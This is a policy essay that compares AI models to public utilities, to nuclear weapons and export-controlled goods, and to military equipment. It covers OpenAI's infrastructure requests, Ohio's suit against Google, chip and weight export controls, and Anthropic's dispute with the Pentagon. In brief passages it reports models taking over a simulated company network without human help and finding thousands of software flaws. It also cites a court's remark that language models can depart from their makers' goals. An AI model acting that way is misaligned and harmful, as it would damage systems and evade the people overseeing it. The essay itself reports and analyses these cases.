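OpenAI's most detailed requests are in a filing to the White House by its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025). China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, and Lehane wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. Lehane also asked for faster environmental reviews and standard federal rules on connecting large power users to the grid, and asked Congress to extend a tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI data centres, AI servers and grid equipment. *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the filing, describes electricity as "not simply a utility" but a strategic asset.

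A letter the Senate Banking Committee published in November 2025 objected that OpenAI wanted the tax credit to subsidise its data centres, and wanted loan guarantees or grants that could "prop up its risky investments" in them. The objection about the tax credit is accurate, but the one about guarantees and grants goes further than the filing, which asks for grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and copper. OpenAI would still have benefited, because it needs those products.

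Governments often pay for infrastructure because many people benefit without paying the builder. That reason applies better to a transmission line that any power station can use than to a data centre that one company fills with its own work. OpenAI estimated in a filing that the first trillion dollars of AI investment could add more than 5 percent to GDP over three years. But that doesn't show that companies would invest too little without a subsidy, and OpenAI reported in the same filing that it was ahead of schedule on its $500 billion plan. Its case is stronger for the grid, where a shortage of transformers or a slow permit can delay even a company with plenty of money.

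CoreWeave asked the Senate for power "at the lowest possible cost" and for "nationally consistent regulatory frameworks". The federal government has also sought in court to replace state AI laws with one national rule. Electricity is a poor precedent for such a rule because state commissions still approve the electricity prices that American households pay.

E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs* reported that by January 2026 household utility bills had risen in dozens of states and President Trump was demanding that technology companies "pay their own way". Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) presented AI as the latest in a series of American building projects that included canals, railroads, the grid and airports. Microsoft promised to ask for electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres,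 and called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" for such a profitable industry to ask the public to pay.

OpenAI took a similar position on energy in a policy paper that April. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026) reports that the company wanted data centres to pay their own energy costs. But OpenAI also asked policymakers to view access to models as they had viewed access to electricity and the internet, and to subsidise it, according to Tech Policy Press' critical article *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*.

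### The duties of a utility

A company that calls its model a utility should be able to say which of a utility's duties it would accept. In the United States, the constitutional basis for many of these duties is *Munn v. Illinois* (1876). The Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that set maximum prices for storing grain in Chicago's warehouses, reasoning that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control of it.

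Electricity and telephone companies have had four main kinds of duty, though not everywhere or at all times:

| Duty | Electricity and telephones | What AI companies have said about models |
|---|---|---|
| Price control | A regulator approves the rates | Altman wants to sell by the meter, but hasn't offered to let a regulator set the price |
| Service to all | The company must serve any customer in its area who pays | Lehane supports free basic tools for everyone, but not open access to the most advanced systems |
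| Standards | Binding rules on safety and reliability | Altman said government-backed standards could help but weren't needed; Smith and Intrator said they were |
| Separation | The owner of the network must let rivals use it, or can't sell certain services over it | Lehane supports easy switching between products, but hasn't offered to separate models from applications |

Altman resists price control. If computing power runs short, he told the BlackRock audience, either the price rises until only rich people can afford AI, or society makes "central planning decisions" about who gets it, which he said almost always go badly. He wants to build enough capacity to avoid both. A utility regulator would agree about building capacity, but would also want a rule for the years before it is ready.

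OpenAI came closest to accepting a duty to serve everyone when *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025) described AI as "akin to electricity or clean water". An electricity company, however, doesn't give its poorer customers a weaker current. OpenAI can reasonably answer that its strongest models carry risks that ordinary electricity doesn't, but then the comparison fails on equal service, where it would have placed a burden on the company.

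Lehane also wanted governments to require that people be able to move their data and preferences from one AI product to another. This would impose a real duty on OpenAI too, but it would also help OpenAI compete with what Lehane called "Big Tech platforms", which can build their own AI into the phones and office software that people already use.

At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether AI needed standards backed by NIST, the federal standards agency. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Cantwell compares these to the standards that helped electricity spread. Smith, Intrator and the head of the chipmaker AMD supported them, while Altman said "I don't think we need it." Smith added that industry usually writes such standards before NIST adopts them. The standards mostly help products work together, and agreeing to them is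 a much smaller concession than accepting a regulator who can fine a company for an outage.

### What governments adopted

Governments have mostly acted on the claim about physical infrastructure. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 made building infrastructure one of its three pillars. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and told the Commerce Department to start a financial support programme that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. That October, the Energy Department asked the federal electricity regulator to write standard rules for connecting large power users. OpenAI welcomed the move in its filing.

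The European Union has spent public money more directly. Its "AI factories" are supercomputing centres where startups and researchers can get computing time. Intrator told the Senate that the EU had also announced €20 billion for five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. An AI factory is more like a public road than a company's own data centre is, because outsiders can use it, but a model that a startup trains there is still the startup's product.

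China's planning agency listed AI, cloud computing and data centres as "new infrastructure" in 2020, as part of a push for investment. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that China also treats AI as information infrastructure, which means it has to meet rules on security and on keeping data in the country. These rules concern state control over data and networks, and have little to do with fair prices for customers.

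Some laws come close to treating a model as infrastructure. Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but did not include models themselves. The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running electricity or water supplies or road traffic. That rule protects infrastructure from faulty AI, but doesn't classify the AI as infrastructure. The US definition of critical infrastructure includes "virtual" systems whose loss would be debilitating. This could one day describe a widely used model, though the label brings few binding duties by itself.

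The best example of a law that gives weight to dependence on a model is an annex to the EU's AI Act. When the Commission decides whether a model below the computing threshold has systemic risk, it can consider how many people rely on it, and it presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use the model. If the Commission finds systemic risk, the provider must test the model and report incidents, but the Act does not control its prices or impose a duty to serve. No legislature appears to have made a model a public utility or a common carrier.

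### Ohio's suit against Google

A common carrier is a business, such as a railway, that transports people or property for anyone who pays. In June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier. Yost said Google favoured results that earned it money over more useful ones. Ohio wanted to impose a common carrier's obligations on Google, which resisted. No AI company had proposed the comparison.

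A judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2022, which the Ohio Attorney General celebrated in *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022). But in August 2025 Judge James Schuck ruled for Google because a common carrier doesn't select what it carries, according to MLex's *Google not a common carrier, Ohio state court judge rules* (2025). Yost appealed, and on June 8, 2026, the Ohio Court of Appeals also ruled for Google.

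The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Andrew King's opinion. Under Ohio common law, a common carrier must transport other people or their property and offer to serve everyone on the same terms.

King found that Google failed the first because it doesn't deliver anyone's property unaltered. Ohio had compared a search to a telephone call. King answered that a user's query travels to Google much as a voice travels down a line, but Ohio was complaining about the results. Carriers "do not create the cargo they transport", King wrote, whereas Google had composed the results itself by ranking and filtering.

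On the second requirement, King wrote that courts had traditionally asked whether a carrier's rates were fair, and Google charges its users nothing. This reasoning is weaker, because a business can serve everyone without charging a price for a court to review, and anybody can type a query into Google. The lack of a price makes it hard to design a remedy, but it isn't evidence that Google picks its customers.

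King added that federal law might override a state rule of this kind, and that forcing Google to rank pages differently would raise First Amendment problems. The opinion cites the Baidu decision, so Google was still benefiting in 2026 from the newspaper comparison it paid for in 2012.

### What the ruling means for models

At the hearing in April, King had asked whether a win for Ohio could open services like ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). On the first requirement, a chatbot is even less like a railway than a search engine is, because it writes a new answer instead of sending people to pages that others wrote. A cloud company that runs a customer's model on rented machines would be a better candidate, since it returns the model's output without choosing it.

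Price, by contrast, supports the comparison to infrastructure. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models pay for each token, as Altman's image of a meter suggests, so a regulator would have a rate to review. King found no such rate in Google's case.

King also left room for legislatures, which under *Munn* can regulate more widely than a court can by itself. An electricity company is a utility even though it generates and sells its own product, so a legislature wouldn't need to show that a model carries anything. The law professor Eric Goldman, a scathing critic of the suit, reads the opinion as a warning to legislatures too, because King wrote that common carrier status would trigger First Amendment review (*Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, 2026). That warning applies most clearly to rules about which results or answers a company must show. A cap on the price per token, or a duty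 to give customers notice before cutting them off, would interfere much less with what a model's maker chooses to say.

Goldman doubts that Ohio will keep litigating now that Yost has left office, and half-jokingly predicts a second round over AI answers.

### Should governments regulate models like utilities?

The classic reason for controlling a utility's prices is natural monopoly, which exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In a simple version, a supplier's average cost is

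average cost = F/Q + c

F is a company's fixed cost of being in business, Q is the quantity it sells, and c is the cost of supplying one more unit. For an electricity network, F is the cost of the wires. A rival would have to run a second set down the same street, and each company would spread the cost of its own wires over fewer customers.

Every rival also has to train its own model, which is a fixed cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $1 billion, answering questions costs $1 per million tokens, and customers buy 10 billion units of a million tokens each. A single supplier's average cost is $1.10 per unit. If two suppliers split the market equally, each has an average cost of $1.20, about 9 percent more. Customers might gladly pay the difference to have a choice. The case for a monopoly gets stronger if training costs rise faster than sales, and weaker if most spending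 goes to answering questions.

Altman's remarks support some of the case for regulation. He said that OpenAI, which had just raised $110 billion, has to commit to infrastructure further in advance than companies in any other industry seem to. Customers can also become dependent on a supplier, because a business that has tuned its product to one model can't replace it quickly if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the model. An army may have the same problem. The supplier may also be a competitor, since OpenAI sells models to companies whose products compete with ChatGPT.

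The main objection is that customers have alternatives. Smith's testimony named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Microsoft as developers of models, and anyone with enough hardware can run a downloadable one. Altman expects the basic scientific principles to become so well known that they "will fit on a T-shirt". This makes a natural monopoly in models seem unlikely. But Altman also thinks companies will differ most in how much infrastructure they have, so if a monopoly develops, it may be in computing power.

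Prices also change too fast for ordinary rate regulation. Altman said in his Senate testimony that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If a regulator had spent a year deciding on a fair price for GPT-4, the decision would have come too late to matter to most customers. However, these falls are for a given level of ability and don't guarantee a low price for the newest model, which no other model may match for a few months.

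Nobody has shown that any model is a natural monopoly, so the case for price control is weak at present. Rules that help customers leave a supplier can be justified without a monopoly. American mobile phone companies, for example, compete but still have to let customers keep their numbers when they switch. Lehane's proposal on moving data between AI products is similar.

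## The model as a weapon

Companies that describe AI as infrastructure usually want governments to help build more of it. People who call it a weapon, including some who run AI companies, want to restrict who has it, or at least to know who does.

They nearly always have nuclear weapons in mind, but they ask for different things:

- AI will decide the balance of power between states, as nuclear arms did, so a government should get it first or stop its rivals from catching up.
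- Advanced AI is a dangerous material, so an authority should license and inspect whoever handles it.
- Chips and model weights are military goods, so a government should control their export. Weights are a model's trained parameters, stored as a file.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI resets the geopolitical balance of power "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He wrote that a country three years behind its rival could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny both to adversaries.

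American officials have used the same comparison to argue for a race. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. The following year, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Someone who says only that AI is like nuclear weapons could be asking for either of two policies that are hard to combine. One is a race to build the technology, as the Manhattan Project raced to build a bomb. The other is inspections to keep others from building it, as nuclear inspectors try to do with bombs.

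### OpenAI's proposal for inspectors

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed inspections for future AI systems far more capable than people. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build such systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

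The new agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. Altman and his colleagues thought tracking computing power and electricity might make this workable. They wanted individual countries, not the agency, to decide what an AI may say.

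They also wanted to let companies build less capable models without licences or audits, and judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. The proposal was therefore consistent with OpenAI's claim to EU officials the year before that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, and it wouldn't have restricted anything OpenAI was selling.

The argument for inspectors can be set out in five steps:

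1. Anyone who wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
2. These materials are hard to make and have few other uses, and inspectors can detect and measure them.
3. Inspectors who keep track of the materials can therefore catch attempts to build a bomb without closing power stations.
4. Superintelligence could be as dangerous as a bomb, and its makers also need something that inspectors can measure.
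5. So an international agency should inspect the projects that build it.

The third step depends on bookkeeping. Inspectors at a nuclear plant compare its records with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 60 and has 82 at the end. Eight kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

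This method doesn't work for model weights. A thief who copies them leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing. At two bytes per parameter, even the largest Llama 3.1 model is only about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Chips are a closer counterpart to enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews a 2024 study in which Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing hardware because it is physical and comes from a few suppliers. But they also point out that chips give off no detectable radiation, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of trained weights. Once somebody publishes the weights, it is too late to restrict the model by controlling the chips that trained it.

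| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to make | Yes | Yes | Hard to train, easy to copy |
| Inspectors can count it | Yes | Yes, if they can find it | No |
| Useful to someone in another country | Only after shipment | Yes, over the internet | Yes, over the internet |
| Mostly civilian uses | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row causes the most trouble for inspectors. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent, and a laboratory can measure the difference. No measurement of a chip shows whether its owner is designing drugs or planning a cyberattack. To find out, an inspector would have to examine what the chips are doing, which means seeing the company's most valuable secrets.

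Baker, in another study covered by the review, is more hopeful. If governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early, Baker argues, checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as difficult as checking nuclear arms agreements, which they have managed. OpenAI's idea of tracking computing power and electricity fits this approach well, but such tracking works only while the most dangerous models need enormous clusters of chips.

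Inspectors depend on governments letting them in, even when they are monitoring plutonium. Quartz responded to OpenAI's proposal by noting that North Korea had expelled IAEA inspectors and left the agency in 1994. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb twelve years later.

### Copying a rule and learning a lesson

These differences are a strong argument against copying the IAEA, but a much weaker one against learning from nuclear history. Peace researcher Sophia Hatz argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

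One of the review's examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear activities, including American ones. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They add that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The comparison assumes only that governments distrust each other about AI as they did about bombs, which is much easier to believe than that model weights resemble plutonium.

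Ord also found that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security, and concluded that AI companies shouldn't postpone safety research in the hope of keeping a long lead. The lesson is stronger for AI because a spy can copy a finished model, which wasn't possible with a finished bomb.

Hatz's distinction is sound, but advocates can abuse it. Someone can propose an "IAEA for AI" because the name makes the plan sound tried and tested, then answer every objection by saying the comparison was only meant to be instructive. Readers can fairly ask which parts of the agency the advocate would keep. OpenAI's proposal includes inspections, audits and limits on deployment, so the company has to show that those would work for AI.

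Nuclear power offers different lessons from nuclear weapons. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI companies are "hostages of one another", because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow and a serious accident would discredit them all. Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But they also needed a government licence to run a reactor, so their experience supports self-regulation alongside a regulator and is little evidence of how self-regulation works without one.

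Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison because it hides how AI does harm. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the order leads directly to deaths. The head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model, but any harm comes later, from what many users do with it. She quotes two other experts who say nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful technology that the public can use and improve.

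Gibbons accepts that the comparison usefully draws attention to how much power a few individuals have, and her objection to it doesn't support the tool argument. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a government that thinks it is racing to build a bomb will find it hard to wait. She worries that talk of a new Manhattan Project points policy in the wrong direction.

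### Amodei, Huang and the sale of chips to China

The sharpest dispute over the nuclear comparison concerns chips. In January 2026 Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that it would be "crazy" to ship advanced chips to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). President Trump had just allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

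Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "stupid". Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

Taken literally, Amodei's comparison is wrong, because a chip can't destroy a city and, unlike a warhead, has civilian uses such as helping to run a hospital. But Huang's reply doesn't settle much either, because the graphics card in a teenager's computer is far less powerful than a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Governments could control the most powerful chips without restricting ordinary ones, just as they control enriched uranium even though ordinary soil contains uranium.

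The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a better version to Huang in April 2026. He compared chips to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses but which the United States wouldn't send just anywhere. Anthropic had recently announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More chips would let China train such a model sooner and run many more copies of it.

Huang answered, "We're not enriched uranium," and described his product as a chip that the Chinese "can make themselves". This is his best argument, because export controls are worth having only if the chips are scarce. Huang said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips, that China had enough electricity to make up for less efficient ones, and that clever algorithms had contributed more to AI's progress than hardware. He also said that Anthropic had trained Mythos with a "fairly mundane" amount of computing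 power, which China already had.

Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and quoted Chinese executives who called the shortage their main obstacle. He asked why they would buy Nvidia's chips if their own were good enough. "Because our chips are better," Huang said, adding that this was mainly because they were easier to program. But a chip that lets Chinese engineers get more done still helps them build a model like Mythos.

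So the two men mostly disagreed about how much a sale would add to China's computing power, which can't be determined from a comparison with uranium. If China has a tenth of America's computing power, buying another tenth would double it, but if China has half, the same purchase would increase it by only a fifth.

Huang also thought Patel's reasoning went too far, since it would apply equally to memory chips and electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict exports of equipment for making advanced memory. US export law already covers many ordinary products that could help a foreign army, so accepting controls on AI chips doesn't commit anyone to banning exports of everything an AI company uses.

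Huang argued that refusing to sell chips to Chinese developers would lead them to switch to Chinese hardware, and that the rest of the world might follow. He blamed similar policies for America's loss of its telecommunications industry. Whether he is right about the effects of refusing to sell doesn't depend on how closely chips resemble uranium.

The case for controls also depends on how dangerous the next models will be. Brookings published an argument that restricting chips makes less sense if superintelligence isn't close. It suggested that models were no longer improving much with scale. The reasoning is fair, but progress in 2026 is evidence against its premise.

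### Model weights under export control

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States put the weights of some models under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out the rule, which covered closed models (those whose makers don't publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

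In the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts instructions for making a weapon and help them when something went wrong. The bureau also listed cyberattacks and mass surveillance as risks, and noted benefits for health care, education and food. It treated the models as "dual-use", the legal term for goods with both civilian and military uses. That class, which also includes some machine tools and chemicals, suits a model far better than nuclear weapons do.

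Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes how the control would have worked. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied places could have sent weights without a licence to most countries, though not to China or others under an American arms embargo, if the recipient stored them securely. The bureau wanted the licence requirement to apply worldwide because anyone who has copied a set of weights can send it anywhere instantly.

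The export rule did not cover published weights, and it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. An export licence can't keep a file out of foreign hands once anyone can download it, so the exemption makes sense if a model is a file. It would be strange for a weapon, since nobody would lift the controls on plutonium because some of it was already on sale. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

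Under the exemption, a company could have published its weights for the whole world without a licence. It would have needed one to give them to a single customer in China, and the government would probably have refused. Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment may protect them as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but wants any licensing system to include free speech safeguards anyway.

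Encryption is a closer precedent than uranium. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. The software was easy to copy, foreigners could write their own, and banks and online shops needed it. In 2000 the government dropped most licensing requirements for published source code. Like encryption software, models are files with mostly civilian uses, and officials again exempted what was already public. But the government has a better reason to worry about models, because encryption mainly protects information, while some models can also break into the systems that hold it.

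Companies never had to comply with the rule on weights. The Commerce Department began withdrawing it on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). AGORA, a policy database, lists the rule as defunct in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The department objected to the rule's burden on American companies and its effect on relations with other countries, but didn't deny that models could help people make weapons.

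About a year later, in June 2026, the department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models after concerns about the release of Fable 5. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's handling of vulnerabilities. The 2025 rule would have applied to every closed model above a published threshold, but in this case, by the official's account, the government had lost trust in one company because of its conduct.

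Open models again got easier treatment that summer. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration had exempted American open models from its new safety review, which was voluntary.

### Controls on chips, and China's draft

The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and it kept doing so after withdrawing the rule on model weights. The H200 decision relaxed these controls by allowing sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The government would probably not have agreed to this if it had taken Amodei's comparison literally.

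In November 2026 the US government tightened its chip export controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on foreign data centres that let Chinese customers use American chips over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt.

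Nuclear export controls only have to cover the shipment of uranium, because an engineer in Beijing can't remotely use uranium stored in a Malaysian warehouse. The same engineer can use a chip in a Malaysian data centre almost as well as one down the street, so a government controlling chips also has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. More changes may follow. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects an outcome between the two.

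In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website or an app. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Both governments recognised that an export licence can do little to control a file that anyone can download.

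### What recent cyber tests add

Several laws on advanced models mention weapons without classing a model as one. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, such as in textbooks. Like the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, it treats the model as something that might help a weapon-maker, and requires plans, tests and reports instead of imposing an arms embargo.

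In cyberattacks, a model can do more than assist a human attacker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. They succeeded in every run they completed, but their safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

Results like this are further evidence that a model, like a weapon, can do serious damage to a target its user chooses. They also weaken Huang's suggestion that finding flaws in software is simply "what AI is supposed to do". The other differences between models and weapons remain, and unlike a warhead, a model's skill can also be used to protect the target. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release so that companies could repair the flaws it had found.

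Amodei writes in his essay that biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders. The weapon comparison therefore fits biology better, although the most striking public test results so far are for cyberattacks. A law that treated all dangerous abilities like nuclear material would not account for this difference, and might keep a model from the people who need it to repair their software.

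### Who benefits from calling AI a weapon

Critics say AI companies compare their products to weapons to keep competitors out. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that some accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Huang told Patel that conceding the Chinese market served "the benefit of one company", and that scaring people into thinking of AI as a nuclear bomb did the United States a disservice.

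The charge is plausible because a licence costs a company with thousands of employees proportionally much less than it costs a company with ten. Denying chips to China also hurts Anthropic's Chinese competitors and costs Anthropic almost nothing.

Amodei replies that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. His proposals are better evidence of good faith than this reply. He wants outside testers to check every model above a threshold of computing power for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wants the government to be able to block a release. These rules would apply to Anthropic's own models first. He also thinks models should for now be compared with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and that rules suited to "weaponizable nuclear materials" should wait until models are that dangerous. A company that only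 wanted to frighten regulators would have little reason to make that distinction.

Thresholds like Amodei's and OpenAI's answer part of the charge because they exempt small developers. But a startup would reach the threshold just as it began to compete with the largest companies, so established firms could still benefit. How much would depend on what the tests cost and who runs them. Huang had a commercial interest too, because the controls he opposed reduced Nvidia's sales. Neither man's interest is evidence of whether more chips would help China build a dangerous model.

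## The model as military equipment: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei wants to keep powerful AI away from America's adversaries, but in February 2026 he refused to let the American military use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Officials answered that a supplier doesn't get to choose the military's missions. They treated the model as military equipment, like an aircraft, which an air force can fly wherever it likes after delivery.

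### From a contract to two lawsuits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

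Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI work that August, objected to many other restrictions. He told Pirate Wires that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning missile strikes. In the autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put a similar term in every AI contract.

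On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label from laws against sabotage by suppliers, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without its limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. According to CGTN (2026), no American company had publicly received that label before.

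Hegseth had relied on two laws, from 2010 and 2018. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

### The case for treating a model like an aircraft

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In April Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Republic reported that Michael wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomous weapons.

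Put in terms of aircraft, their argument is:

1. An aircraft maker has no say in which lawful missions its aircraft fly.
2. That is partly because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elects an aircraft maker.
3. It is also because commanders need to know that their equipment will work when they order its use.
4. The military has bought Claude, and commanders depend on it too.
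5. So Anthropic should have no say in which lawful missions the military uses Claude for.

The officials were clear that they wanted a contract term from this argument. Their point about elections is also strong, and Amodei accepted it, writing in his refusal that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But officials could have made this point without comparing Claude to aircraft or anything else, because it concerns the buyer and applies to anything the military buys, including boots and spreadsheets.

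The point about elections also assumes that the law already sets the right limits. Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Officials can answer that Congress, not Amodei, should fix this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) similarly argues, without taking the Pentagon's side, that if the public finds these military uses unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions on them. This is a good answer to who should set the limits, but it doesn't establish that a company has to help with surveillance before Congress acts.

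Whether commanders can rely on Claude depends on how the model behaves and on the terms that come with it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No air force would accept that from an aircraft maker, and Michael's account, if accurate, is the best evidence for his side. However, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

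### Where a model differs from an aircraft

Aircraft makers do set some limits in their manuals, such as a maximum speed and load, and the military doesn't regard these as a veto. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was partly based on a similar limit, because he said Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably. A model's weaknesses are also harder to predict than an aircraft's because people use it for so many different tasks. The court noted that language models can depart from their makers' goals, and that the risk is greater when they act with little supervision.

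But an aircraft manual only warns, and a pilot can ignore it in an emergency, whereas Anthropic's contract prohibited autonomous warfare outright. The aircraft comparison therefore supports a duty to warn the Pentagon about Claude's weaknesses more than a right to forbid the use. It supports the limit on surveillance even less. Amodei did say that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he worried more about what AI could do if it worked as intended.

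Another common reply to the officials is that a manufacturer finishes an aircraft and hands it over, while an AI company keeps changing its model. This is true of a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, but not of the version of Claude that the Pentagon uses. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what users ask. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before approving.

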